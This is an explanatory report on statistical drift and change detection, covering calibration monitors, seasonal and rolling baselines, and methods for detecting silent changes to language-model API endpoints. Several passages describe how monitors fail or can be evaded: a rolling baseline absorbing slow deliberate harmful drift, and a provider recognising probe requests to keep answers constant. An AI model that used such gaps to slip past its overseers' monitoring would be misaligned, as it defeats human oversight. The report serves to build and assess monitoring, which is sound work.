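Farran's PITMonitor uses e-values to check whether a model's calibration has changed. A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. The monitor needs labels and a model that predicts a whole distribution, such as a normal distribution for each patient's length of stay.

For each outcome *y*, the software does the following:

1. Compute the probability that the model gave to values up to *y*. This is the probability integral transform (PIT), and for a normal prediction it is *U* = Φ((*y* − *μ*)/*σ*).
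2. Find the rank *R* of *U* among all *t* values so far, and compute *p* = (*R* − 1 + *V*)/*t*, where *V* is a random number between 0 and 1. If nothing has changed, *p* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.
3. Divide this range into *B* equal bins, each with a starting count of 1. The e-value *e* is *B* times the share of past counts in the bin where *p* falls. Then add 1 to that bin.
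4. Update the total evidence as *M* ← *e*(*M* + *w*), where *w* = 1/(*t*(*t* + 1)) is the stake for a change that starts at reading *t*.
5. Raise an alarm if *M* reaches 1/*α*, which is 20 for *α* = 0.05.

For example, with 100 bins and 1,000 past readings, the counts add up to 1,100. If *p* falls in a bin with a count of 22, the e-value is 100 × 22/1,100 = 2, and the evidence doubles. Since the stakes *w* add up to 1, the total is still a fair bet and Ville's inequality applies.

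The monitor doesn't need a clean reference window. A model that has always been overconfident raises no alarm as long as its overconfidence stays the same. Ranks also limit the effect of outliers, because the highest-ranked outcome counts the same however wrong it is.

Farran tested PITMonitor on FriedmanDrift, a synthetic regression problem, with 10,000 streams for each of three types of change. Each stream had 2,500 readings before the change and 2,500 after. In the local type, the change began in part of the input range and expanded in three stages. The table compares PITMonitor with three of the seven other detectors, all at their default settings. ADWIN compares older and newer parts of a window whose length adapts to the data, HDDM_A tracks how often errors are large, and Page-Hinkley is a variant of CUSUM.

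| Detector | Streams with a false alarm | Detected, abrupt and gradual | Detected, local | Mean delay: abrupt | Gradual | Local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 96.2% | 96.2% | 77 | 189 | 1,919 |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 27 | 27 | 115 |
| HDDM_A | 6.0% | 94.0% | 52.5% | 60 | 168 | 2,032 |
| Page-Hinkley | 99.6% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1 | 6 | 70 |

PITMonitor kept its false alarm rate below the guaranteed limit of 5% and found the change in every stream where it had not already raised a false alarm. ADWIN had fewer false alarms and shorter delays in all three cases, but it limits false alarms only within each window, so the risk of one grows as the stream continues. Page-Hinkley's default threshold does not suit these data, but this result does not show that cumulative sums are unreliable.

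The experiment also did not separately test PITMonitor's main selling point, its ability to detect a loss of calibration while accuracy stays the same. An alarm may also mean that calibration has improved, so the operator has to inspect the PIT values afterwards.

PITMonitor detects a change more slowly after a long stable history. The bin counts from before the change outweigh new ones, and as readings from after the change enter the ranking, later readings stop looking unusual. The evidence can fade before it reaches the threshold. Farran suggests using fewer bins or resetting the counts periodically.

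The 5% guarantee requires the PIT values to be independent and to follow the same distribution until the change. Farran warns that a non-stationary stream may raise the false alarm rate, and notes that FriedmanDrift could not be used to test this because its data are designed to be stationary before the change.

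## Why changing data undermine every baseline

PITMonitor's guarantee and every other method described so far assume that the reference window shows one regime and that new readings come from the same regime until something changes. Such a series is stationary, meaning that its level, spread and correlations stay the same over time. Robust estimators relax this assumption only slightly, by allowing a minority of the readings to be faulty.

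Real logs are seldom stationary. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2025) observes that anomaly detectors often assume stationary data, while drift detectors assume that anomalies are rare, and that both assumptions rarely hold in practice. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, lists several reasons why language model data change over time: users adapt their prompts to earlier answers, the documents a system retrieves change, and providers update the model.

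Data can depart from a stable regime through seasons, dependence between readings, trends and changing volatility.

### Weekends as outliers

Suppose a chatbot averages 100,000 requests a day on weekdays and 60,000 a day at weekends, each with a standard deviation of 2,000. The reference window covers several complete weeks, so two-sevenths of its days fall on weekends.

Every weekend day lies below the median. For half of all days to lie below it, 30% of weekdays must as well, which puts the median at 98.95. The MAD is 2.36 and the scaled MAD is 3.50, not far above the true weekday standard deviation. An ordinary weekend day therefore scores

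(60 − 98.95) / 3.50 = −11.1

and raises an alarm. The median and MAD describe the majority, and weekends are a minority.

The same window has a mean of 88.6 and a standard deviation of 18.2, which is large because it includes the gap between weekdays and weekends. The three-standard-deviation rule therefore accepts anything from 34 to 143. It raises no alarm at weekends, but it would also miss a weekday on which requests fell to 80.

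| Day | Mean and standard deviation | Median and scaled MAD | Separate weekday and weekend baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weekend day (60) | −1.6 | −11.1 | 0 |
| Weekday with a fall to 80 | −0.5 | −5.4 | −10 |
| Weekend day with a rise to 100 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 20 |

The robust score detects the weekday fall, but the operator would have to pick it out from about 104 false alarms a year. The score also misses the weekend rise, because 100 is normal on most days.

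*Automatic Anomaly Detection in the Cloud Via Statistical Learning* describes the same problem at Twitter. The three-standard-deviation rule missed anomalies within the daily cycle, even when the engineers split the series into two windows and calculated a standard deviation for each. Moving averages smoothed away most of these anomalies. The engineers therefore removed the seasonal pattern first and applied the median and MAD to what remained.

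### Seasonal references

The simplest remedy is to compare weekdays with weekdays and weekends with weekends. Tokars, Burkom and colleagues (2009), in *Enhancing Time-Series Detection Algorithms for Automated Biosurveillance*, tested this on a US system for detecting disease outbreaks. They added artificial cases to real daily counts and measured how often the software detected them, holding alerts to 1% of days.

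The data came from military clinics and hospital emergency departments. At the clinics, each weekday had 16% to 21% of the week's visits and each weekend day had 3% to 4%. At the emergency departments, visits hardly varied by day of the week. The table shows the share of additions detected with a 28-day baseline.

| Data | One baseline | Separate baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Military clinics, number of cases | 62.0% | 77.0% |
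| Military clinics, adjusted for total visits | 79.4% | 82.0% |
| Emergency departments, number of cases | 62.8% | 60.5% |
| Emergency departments, adjusted for total visits | 64.8% | 62.1% |

Separate baselines helped where there was a weekly pattern but did slightly worse elsewhere, because the software had to go further back in time to find comparable days. *Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection* similarly reports that separating weekdays from weekends barely changed forecast errors in New York City's data.

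Adjusting for total visits helped even more with the military data, because cases and total visits both fall at weekends. An operator can get much of the same benefit by monitoring a chatbot's refusal rate instead of its number of refusals.

Seasonal references need a longer history. Collecting 28 weekend days takes 14 weeks, and learning a yearly pattern takes years. In *Can long-term historical data from electronic medical records improve surveillance for epidemics*, the seasonal forecasting models used two to four years of data, while the simpler weekday and weekend baselines used seven days each. Public holidays also disrupt the weekly pattern. Tokars and colleagues had to count them as weekend days for the military clinics, many of which close on holidays.

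Some patterns in data depend on conditions other than the date, such as whether it is day or night. *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) gives the example of a model that classifies pictures of animals. Its reference data contain day and night images, so a batch from one night differs from them even if nothing is wrong. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) points out that a test for equal distributions would raise an alarm at every step of the night and so hide unexpected changes. Cobb and Van Looveren write that operators commonly respond by making the detector less sensitive, which also makes it worse at finding the changes that matter.

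In their method, the operator names a context that may vary, such as the time of day or the weather. The test measures how much the data have changed for a given context and averages these differences over the contexts in the new batch. To set the threshold, the software repeatedly reassigns the labels "reference" and "new" among the records. The chance that a record gets the label "new" depends on its context, so when a night batch is tested, most of the records relabelled "new" still come from the night.

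The method cannot detect shift in a context that the reference window did not cover. By design, it also does not detect changes in how common each context is. For example, if the operator uses request topic as the context and the number of medical questions triples, that increase does not trigger an alarm.

### Dependence between readings

As noted earlier, correlation between neighbouring readings usually makes the standard error formula too optimistic. If *ρₖ* is the correlation between readings *k* steps apart, the variance of the mean of *n* readings is

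(*σ*²/*n*) × [1 + 2 Σ (1 − *k*/*n*) *ρₖ*]

where the sum runs from *k* = 1 to *n* − 1. For independent readings the bracket is 1. Suppose instead that neighbours have a correlation of 0.5 and that the correlation halves with each further step. In a long window, the sum approaches 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1, so the bracket approaches 3. A window of 300 such readings is only as informative as 100 independent ones.

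A monitor that assumes independent observations sets its limits at three standard errors from the mean. If correlation makes the variance of the mean three times as large, those limits are only 3/√3 = 1.73 true standard errors away, and the false alarm rate rises from 0.27% to 8.3%. With a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring observations, the variance is 19 times as large as under independence, and the false alarm rate is 49%.

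A window's median is affected slightly less. For normally distributed readings with a correlation of 0.5, its variance grows by a factor of 2.3 and the false alarm rate rises to about 5%. The problem here is that ordinary values carry overlapping information, whereas robust estimators limit the influence of extreme values.

An operator can calculate the limits from the correct variance or, as described earlier, monitor the residuals of a forecast. *Investigating the performance of the Phase II Hotelling T2 chart* (Ahmadi Nadi, Celano and Steiner, 2025) compares the two approaches for several correlated measurements, using the multivariate form of the formula above. Charting the original observations with corrected limits consistently outperformed charting the residuals. But the comparison assumes that the correlations are known from a large sample of a stable process, so it still depends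 on the original assumption.

Correlation is also hard to separate from drift. *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series; The Case for Continuous Adaptation* (2018) proves that a data stream with concept drift also has dependence over time. In the weekend example, the random variation is independent from day to day, yet neighbouring days have a correlation of 0.30 because the level changes at weekends and a weekday usually follows a weekday. Software that treated this correlation as noise would widen the limits to cover the weekly pattern.

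*A Remark on Concept Drift for Dependent Data* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) argues that stationarity is the wrong definition of "no drift" when data are dependent. A strongly correlated series can stay far from its average for a long time even if it is stationary, and in a short log this looks the same as a shift.

Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, show how large the effect can be on real data. They monitored a fixed classifier's recall and specificity, the shares of positive and negative cases that it identified correctly. They first shuffled the data, which removes dependence and drift, and set thresholds so that 5% of runs had a false alarm. When they restored the original order, 68% to 99% of runs had a false alarm.

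They then estimated how much dependence had increased the variance and corrected the test statistic for it. The table shows how one of their detectors performed on a stream of electricity-market records and a stream of flight records. The "fault" is a deliberate corruption of the classifier's most important inputs.

| Share of runs | Electricity | Flights |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm, uncorrected | 99% | 73% to 78% |
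| False alarm, corrected | 22% to 25% | 45% to 51% |
| Fault detected, uncorrected | 91% to 97% | 91% to 95% |
| Fault detected, corrected | 9% to 29% | 60% to 81% |

The correction, which used the entire series to estimate the dependence, removed many false alarms but also much of the ability to detect the fault. When Prati and de Faria used only the first 600 steps of each stream, as a live monitor might, 56% to 74% of runs still had a false alarm. They attribute the remaining alarms to real drift in the data, so "false" here means only that nobody had introduced a fault.

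### Block resampling

An operator who does not know how the readings are correlated can use block resampling to estimate how much a statistic varies. The software draws blocks of consecutive readings from the reference window, joins them into an artificial series of the original length and computes the statistic. It repeats this perhaps 2,000 times and sets the limits from the results. Readings within a block keep their original order, so the artificial series retains most of the dependence between them.

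The blocks have to be long compared with the span over which readings are correlated. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, the true variance factor is 3. Single readings give a factor of 1, blocks of five give about 2.2, and blocks of ten give 2.6. Limits based on blocks of ten would give a false alarm rate of about 0.5%, close to the intended 0.27%. Longer blocks do better on average, but a window of 200 readings contains only ten separate blocks of 20, so the estimate becomes less reliable. When Prati and de Faria lengthened their blocks from 100 steps to 1,000 on the electricity data, their uncertainty intervals widened, a sign that the shorter blocks had missed some of the variation.

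Block resampling accounts for dependence within one regime, but it cannot reproduce a regime missing from the window. If the window contains two regimes, the resampled series vary more, and the limits widen enough that real changes similar in size to the difference between the regimes no longer trigger an alarm.

### Trends and changing volatility

A trend moves the normal level continuously. Suppose a metric has a standard deviation of 1 and starts a harmless rise of 0.05 a day. With a fixed baseline, a typical reading passes the limit of 3 standard deviations after 60 days, and most later readings raise alarms.

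A rolling baseline of 200 days has the opposite problem. Once the trend fills the window, the mean is about 100 days behind, so a new reading is 5 units above it. But the trend has also spread the window's readings over a range of 10 units, which raises the standard deviation to 3.1. The score is 5/3.1 = 1.6, which is too low to raise an alarm. Before the trend fills the window, the typical score peaks at about 2.0, or 2.3 with the median and MAD.

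A steeper trend increases the baseline's lag behind the current data and the spread within the window in the same proportion. Once the trend fills the window, the typical score therefore can't rise much above √3 ≈ 1.73, however steep the trend. With the median and scaled MAD, the limit is even lower, at 1.35. A low score is harmless if the trend reflects a growing user base, but a model whose error rises steadily for months gets the same score.

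Volatility, the size of the random variation, can change even if the level does not. A rate's volatility changes whenever traffic does. If a chatbot refuses 5% of requests, the standard error of its refusal rate on a day with *n* requests is √(0.05 × 0.95/*n*), which is 0.22 percentage points for 10,000 requests and 0.69 for 1,000. Limits set three standard errors either side of 5% for days with 10,000 requests would flag about 34% of ordinary days with 1,000.

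Suppose weekdays have 10,000 requests each and weekend days have 1,000, and the operator pools them in one baseline. The scaled MAD mostly reflects the weekdays, so a three-standard-deviation rule based on it flags 22% of ordinary weekend days. Using the standard deviation instead reduces this to 7%, but the limits applied to weekdays are then 1.24 percentage points, compared with 0.65 for a baseline of weekdays alone.

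If a rate's volatility changes with the number of daily requests, the operator can correct for this by dividing each day's deviation by the standard error for that day's request count. When the cause of the changing volatility is unknown, the software has to estimate the spread from recent readings, and this estimate soon adapts to a harmful increase in variability too.

### How a rolling baseline absorbs a shift

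Operators use both fixed and rolling references. Pullu and colleagues, for example, compared the Trendyol data with a fixed reference, but on another data set they compared each window with the one just before it.

Suppose a metric with a standard deviation of 1 suddenly rises by 4 and stays there. A fixed baseline gives a typical new reading a score of 4 from then on. With a rolling window of 200 readings, new readings gradually replace old ones. When *m* of the 200 come from after the rise, their share is *p* = *m*/200. The window's mean has then risen by 4*p*, and its variance has grown from 1 to 1 + 16*p*(1 − *p*), because the window now contains two levels. A typical new reading therefore scores

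*z* = 4(1 − *p*) / √(1 + 16*p*(1 − *p*))

When the window contains eight shifted readings, *p* is 0.04 and a typical shifted reading scores 3.02. A ninth lowers that score to 2.94, which is too low to raise an alarm.

The median and MAD change more slowly. With 30 shifted readings, 15% of the window lies around the new level. The median is then the 59th percentile of the old readings (0.5/0.85 = 59%), which is 0.22. The scaled MAD has risen from 1 to 1.25, so the score is (4 − 0.22)/1.25 = 3.0. The next shifted reading lowers the score to just below 3.

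| Shifted readings in the window | Score with mean and standard deviation | Score with median and scaled MAD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| 20 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| 30 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 60 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 |

A baseline built on robust estimators still absorbs the shift, but more slowly, especially when the shift is large. With the mean and standard deviation, typical readings at the new level are no longer flagged once about 20 of the 200 readings have shifted, however large the rise. The median and MAD can keep flagging an extremely large rise until almost half the window has changed. Once most of the window is at the new level, a return to the old level would look anomalous.

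A longer baseline window gives the operator more time to notice a shift but adapts more slowly to harmless changes. A short window absorbs a shift quickly, and its estimates are less reliable. For independent, normally distributed readings, a three-standard-deviation rule with a rolling mean and standard deviation has a false alarm rate of 0.31% with a window of 200 readings but 3.1% with a window of seven. The size of the test window involves a similar trade-off. According to *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), large windows may miss rapid changes, while small ones may miss gradual ones.

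The operator can also leave a gap between the rolling window and the readings under test. Tokars and colleagues excluded the two days before each tested day so that the start of an outbreak would not raise the baseline it was tested against. The gap only delays the outbreak's entry into the baseline by two days.

### Control charts for groups of agents

Choosing a baseline is particularly difficult for systems that are supposed to learn. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated five language-model agents that asked each other questions and stored the answers. Of the 50 questions, 40 had permanent answers, while the answers to the other ten changed from time to time, as with questions about the weather.

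Agents that never replaced a stored answer soon got only about 20% of the changing questions right, no better than chance. Agents that updated their memories did much better. So the group's behaviour had to change for the system to work properly.

The software monitored the group by embedding the agents' answers as vectors, comparing the vectors across agents and times, and reducing the results to one number for each time step. A control chart showed whether this number was within a few standard deviations of the mean. Helm and colleagues compared a fixed baseline, taken from steps 100 to 300, with a rolling baseline of 200 steps. Ordinary learning repeatedly triggered alarms with the fixed baseline, but the readings stayed mostly within the limits with the rolling one.

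A rolling baseline eventually becomes unable to detect any lasting shift in level. Suppose the level rises and stays higher. Once every reading in the window comes from after the rise, the window's mean has risen by the same amount as the new readings, and its standard deviation is the same as before. A new reading is therefore as far from the mean as it would have been without the rise, so the probability of an alarm is also unchanged.

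The same argument applies to the median and MAD, since adding a constant to every reading moves the median by that constant and leaves the MAD unchanged. It also applies to a CUSUM with a rolling reference, which accumulates evidence of a shift only while the shift is entering the window. Helm and colleagues also prove, under additional assumptions, that a rolling baseline can absorb deliberate harmful change if the change is slow enough.

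The experiment's charts use the ordinary mean and standard deviation, so we don't know how much longer robust estimates would have kept a shift visible. The proof assumes that normal readings are independent and follow one distribution, which Helm and colleagues acknowledge is not true of their own simulation. They expect the result to extend to dependent data but do not prove it. The software computed the monitored number from the whole run, including later steps, which a live monitor could not do.

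Helm and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that no monitoring procedure can both tolerate legitimate learning and detect harmful drift by every possible adversary. They do establish that a fixed baseline fails to tolerate legitimate learning and that a rolling baseline misses harmful drift by some adversaries.

The conjecture is most plausible for a monitor that uses only one series of numbers. If useful learning and harmful drift produce the same numbers, no rule based on those numbers can distinguish them. A monitor with other evidence, such as a set of questions with known answers, might distinguish them. Helm and colleagues expect the trade-off to remain even with access to a model's internal activations or records of its tool use, but they describe this as an open question.

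### Differencing, paired baselines and resets

The seasonal differencing that STAD uses can also serve as a monitor. The difference between a weekday's request count and the count seven days earlier has a standard deviation of 2√2 ≈ 2.83, so a weekday drop from 100 to 80 scores −7.1, compared with −10 against a weekday baseline.

But if requests remain at 80, the following week's differences are around zero and the alarms stop. Differencing in effect uses a single reading as a rolling baseline, so after one season the baseline fully includes the shift. A single faulty day also causes two alarms, one when it happens and one in the opposite direction a week later. The method is therefore useful for detecting when a change begins, but not for checking whether it continues.

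A better approach for lasting changes is to run a fixed and a rolling baseline together, because different events produce different patterns of alarms.

| Event | Rolling baseline | Fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|
| One faulty reading | one alarm | one alarm |
| Large lasting step | alarms that soon stop | alarms that continue |
| Slow drift | usually no alarm | alarms once the total change is large enough |

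For the trend of 0.05 a day, the fixed baseline starts to raise alarms after about two months, while the rolling one raises none. The operator then knows that the change was gradual, but still has to find out whether it is harmful. In a system that learns, the fixed baseline will sooner or later raise alarms continuously, so it makes sense to respond to its first alarms with a scheduled review rather than treat them as an emergency. Using both baselines doesn't fix their other weaknesses, so each still needs seasonal references and limits that allow for dependence.

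The operator can reset the fixed baseline after a review. A reset is also appropriate when the operator knows the regime has changed, for example after installing a new model version. Xie notes that after such a break, old calibration guarantees may have to be suspended and rebuilt.

A reset leaves the monitor with little data at first. With ten independent, normally distributed readings in the new window, the ordinary three-standard-deviation rule has a false alarm rate of 1.9%. More seriously, if the new version is faulty from the start, its faults become part of the new baseline. Before resetting, the operator should compare readings from the new version with the old baseline and explain any difference.

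Software can also reset the baseline whenever it detects a change. *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026) does this for a model that predicts interference in wireless networks. Its reference window starts at the last detected change, so it is short at first and grows while conditions remain stable. If the detector misses a change, the window is not reset and contains data from both before and after the change. In the paper's simulations, the detector found abrupt steps within a few hundred samples but took about ten times as long to find gradual ramps and shifts in network load alone. In two of the load scenarios, it missed the change entirely in about a quarter of runs.

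## Detecting changes in language-model services

Much software relies on a language model that another company runs, which it reaches through an endpoint, the network address at which the provider offers that model. The provider may change the model without notice, so the software's operator cannot plan a baseline reset for each new version. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, point out that an endpoint can stay fast and available while its answers change. They list new weights, new hardware and changes to the software that runs the model among the possible causes. A provider may also save money by quietly serving a quantised model, which stores its weights less precisely. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, set out to detect such substitutions.

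### What varies when the model stays the same

Two identical requests to a language model often produce different answers. The model generates one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, and the software usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, with a setting called temperature controlling how random the choice is. Even at temperature 0, where the software should always pick the most probable token, answers can differ because servers process requests in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the service is, slightly alters the results of the arithmetic. Providers may also send successive requests to different hardware. A monitor therefore has to turn many answers into numbers and compare their distributions.

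Users are another source of variation. If a chatbot's refusal rate rises from 5% to 8%, the provider may have changed the model, or users may have started to ask more questions that it declines. Sending the same prompts repeatedly distinguishes the two explanations, because a lasting change in the answers must then come from the service. However, fixed prompts can miss a change that affects only other kinds of request, so an operator can also monitor live traffic. If only the live traffic shifts, users are the more likely cause.

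### Log-probability tracking

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and request one token of output. Some endpoints also return the log-probabilities of the 5 to 20 most probable tokens, which carry much more information than the chosen token alone. These numbers fluctuate between identical requests, so the method compares averages:

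1. Send the prompt *N* times in each of two periods.
2. If a token is missing from a response's list, give it the lowest log-probability in that list.
3. Average each token's log-probability over each period.
4. Compute *S*, the average absolute difference between the two periods over all *m* tokens.

With *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* for the two averages of token *i*, the statistic is

*S* = (1/*m*) Σ |*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*|

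For example, if three tokens average −0.5, −1.6 and −3.0 in the first period and −0.7, −1.5 and −3.6 in the second, *S* is (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.6)/3 = 0.3. A permutation test then pools the 2*N* responses and repeatedly splits them at random. The p-value is the share of splits that give an *S* at least as large as the observed one.

To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models further on 1 to 512 examples (fine-tuning), removed some of the weights or added random noise. They compared their method with two others. One uses 100 multiple-choice algebra questions and compares the accuracy on each question. The other, model equality testing, compares 50-token answers to 25 prompts using maximum mean discrepancy. Each test used ten responses per prompt from each model.

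| | Log-probability tracking | Algebra questions | Model equality testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC (95% confidence interval) | 0.92 (0.86–0.96) | 0.88 (0.80–0.94) | 0.67 (0.61–0.73) |
| Input tokens per test | 28 | 210,000 | 29,000 |
| Output tokens per test | 20 | 9,900 | 20,000 |
| Cost per year | $0.14 | $332 | $146 |

The costs assume OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices and one response per prompt every hour, so a test window of ten responses takes ten hours to fill.

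The first two confidence intervals overlap, so log-probability tracking's clearest advantage over the algebra questions is cost. It was also much more sensitive to removed weights, reaching an AUROC of 0.9 when about 0.1% of the weights were gone, compared with 6% for the algebra questions and 50% for model equality testing. It could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. All three methods struggled with LoRA fine-tuning, which changed the weights far less. The experiment simulated traffic from other users but not a provider's mix of hardware, so real endpoints may be noisier.

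The method works only where providers return log-probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, 23% of the reachable endpoints did. A provider could also recognise the monitoring requests and keep its answers to them constant. A change that only makes answers shorter would not be detectable from the first token.

### A field study of 189 endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues then queried 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months and collected over 1.7 million responses. In a combined 42.8 years of tracking, they flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. The rate ranged from 2.2 at Fireworks to zero at three providers, including OpenAI, whose 19 endpoints they tracked for a combined 6.9 years. All but three of the suspected changes affected open-weight models, whose users might expect more stability because anyone can download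 the weights.

No provider confirmed a specific change. The researchers wrote to some of them in June and July 2025 about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, although Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. We therefore don't know how many of the 37 were false alarms or how many changes the method missed. At least one alarm probably came from a superficial change to the software that splits text into tokens, because the tokens' names changed but their probabilities did not.

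### The twelve-standard-deviation rule

The field study used *S* directly instead of the p-value because hourly tests of 189 endpoints at the 5% level would have produced more than 200 false alarms a day. For each new response, the software compared the latest 24 hourly responses with the 24 before them. Each window covered a whole day, so a daily cycle in server load would affect both equally. The software flagged a change if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its running mean, with both the mean and the standard deviation calculated from 100 values of *S*.

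Chauvin and colleagues explain that the minimum of 1.0 filters out small shifts and that the relative limit avoids false alarms on endpoints with high variance. They do not say why they set the relative limit at 12. If *S* followed a normal distribution with a known mean and spread, a limit of 5 would have given about 0.1 false alarms across the study's roughly 375,000 hourly comparisons. If the study needed a limit of 12, either *S* has heavy tails or the running standard deviation is unreliable.

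The standard deviation is probably unreliable because consecutive values of *S* share most of their responses. Values share no responses only if they are at least 48 hours apart, so the running window contains at most three values with no responses in common. A period of low variation can make the estimated spread too small, so that ordinary variation looks extreme. A cut-off of 12 standard deviations makes the resulting false alarms rarer, but without any assumption about the distribution, it guarantees only that at most one value in 145 lies that far above the mean.

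The running baseline is also vulnerable to masking. Suppose *S* normally has a standard deviation of 1, and one earlier value in the window was 50 too high. That value raises the running mean by 0.5 and the running standard deviation to 5.1, so the alarm threshold rises from 12 to about 61 above the normal level. With the median and scaled MAD, the threshold would be about 12.2.

However, one faulty response raises 48 of the 100 values of *S*, because it stays in the newer window for 24 hours and in the older one for another 24. If all 48 are 50 too high, the threshold is 324 with the mean and standard deviation. It is still about 65 with the median and scaled MAD, because 48% contamination is close to their 50% breakdown point. A second faulty response could push the contamination past that point.

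It would therefore be better to make *S* itself robust by using the median of each token's log-probabilities in each window instead of the average. One faulty response in 24 would then hardly change *S*. But the median would also hide a real fault that affects a minority of requests, like the routing bug at Anthropic.

Real changes can enter the baseline too. After an abrupt change, *S* climbs for 24 hours as new responses fill the newer window. The 100 baseline values cannot include the value under test, since no score could then exceed 9.9. But if they come directly before it, they soon include the start of the climb. Even with no other variation, *S* would then score above 12 only in the first three hours, when it has reached at most an eighth of its peak. Since *S* must also exceed 1.0, its peak would have to be above 8 for the rule to detect the change, which means token probabilities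 change by a typical factor of about 3,000. A 24-hour gap between the baseline and the tested value would prevent this, but the published description of the rule does not mention one.

No published study appears to have tested a version of this rule with the median and MAD. Chauvin and colleagues suggest CUSUM charts as an alternative to explore.

### Border inputs

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called B3IT that needs only the text of the answers. It uses border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more tokens are almost tied as the most probable first token. At a low temperature, a tiny change to the model can break the tie. Suppose two tokens are exactly tied and an update raises the model's raw score for one of them by 0.05. That token's probability rises from 50% to 51% at temperature 1, but to 99% at temperature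 0.01.

The software finds border inputs by sending random short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeping those whose answers differ. It then collects 50 reference responses for each of five such prompts. Each later check collects three new responses per prompt, measures how far the token proportions have moved from those in the reference responses, and averages the result over the prompts.

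On altered versions of nine open models, the method reached an AUROC of 0.9 with hourly checks that cost $2.20 a year. The best rival that also relied on text alone scored 0.61 at that price and reached 0.88 only at $67 a year.

With only three responses per prompt, a token can seem to disappear by chance. If two tokens are evenly tied, all three responses are the same a quarter of the time, even if nothing has changed. With five such prompts, the chance that a token seems to have disappeared from at least one of them is 76%. Because a single check is weak evidence, the field study counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four. Unlike the 12-standard-deviation rule, this rule ignores isolated faults of any size, but it takes four days to confirm a change.

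Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight persistent changes. One matches an entry in Together AI's public changelog, which says that requests for one Mistral model were redirected to another on 29 January. Two others, at different providers, may relate to a similar entry. The method does not cover every endpoint. In a separate search of 131 inexpensive endpoints, the researchers found border inputs on at most 78%.

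### Features of longer texts

In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) asked models for longer texts, in the form of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets. They used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare the distributions of simple features such as word count, sentiment and variety of vocabulary. Most of the features distinguished five OpenAI models from one another, although four of the five models had been retired by January 2024.

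An update can happen while the operator is still collecting texts. To simulate this, Dima and colleagues mixed texts from two models and compared collections that differed slightly in the share of texts from each model. With 11,000 texts per collection, they detected a difference of three percentage points from word count in 97% of comparisons, but never a two-point difference. With 22,000 texts per collection, they detected a two-point difference in 84% of comparisons, but never a one-point difference.

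A one-point difference creates a gap of at most 0.01, and with 22,000 texts the test requires a gap of about 0.013, so it is unsurprising that the difference went undetected. But the detection rates of zero are suspicious, because two independent samples should differ significantly in about 5% of comparisons by chance. The collections probably had many texts in common, so the results may not hold for fresh samples.

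They also tested whether the method could detect hidden instructions. They had Llama 3 70B write 3,000 book reviews with its normal instructions and 3,000 with an added line that called it the "darkest and saddest" model, though it was told to ignore this line. Average sentiment, on a scale from −1 to 1, fell from 0.58 to 0.42, and the test easily detected the change. A third set, with a line calling the model the "brightest and happiest", averaged 0.48. The test detected this change too, but sentiment had again fallen, so the direction of the change could not be used to infer what the added line said.

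### Fingerprints from embeddings

Leshin and colleagues monitor endpoints with the program Stability Monitor. Every few hours it sends 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts and turns the answers into embeddings, which together form a fingerprint. It compares each fingerprint with a baseline using the energy distance, which is twice the average distance between points in different samples, minus the average distance between points within each sample. A permutation test gives a p-value, and the program combines successive p-values using e-values. After an alarm, the latest fingerprint becomes the new baseline.

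In tests on a self-hosted model, the first fingerprint after a change in model family, version, serving software or quantisation was enough to detect it. A drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 fingerprints to detect. In December 2025 the program flagged a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware supplier after a machine failed.

Using the same baseline fingerprint for every comparison weakens the statistical guarantee. If that fingerprint happens to be unusual, all later p-values tend to be low. Multiplying the corresponding e-values as if each comparison provided independent evidence could then trigger a false alarm.

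Some endpoints may have no stable baseline. In November 2025, nearly every fingerprint of Kimi K2 served by DeepInfra triggered an alarm, while none from Moonshot, the model's developer, did. Leshin and colleagues acknowledge that constant variation in a provider's infrastructure can make a change hard to distinguish from permanent instability.

### Monitoring live conversations

Fixed prompts do not show how well a service handles its users' actual requests. Xie describes the monitoring of live use as sequential change detection. Each interaction consists of a prompt, a response and any feedback from the user or a tool. The software reduces it to a score *Zₜ*, such as whether the model refused or whether the user corrected the answer. The monitor raises an alarm at the time

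*τ* = the first *t* at which *Wₜ*(*Z*₁, …, *Zₜ*) > *b*

where *W* is a detection statistic, such as a CUSUM, and *b* is a threshold chosen to limit false alarms.

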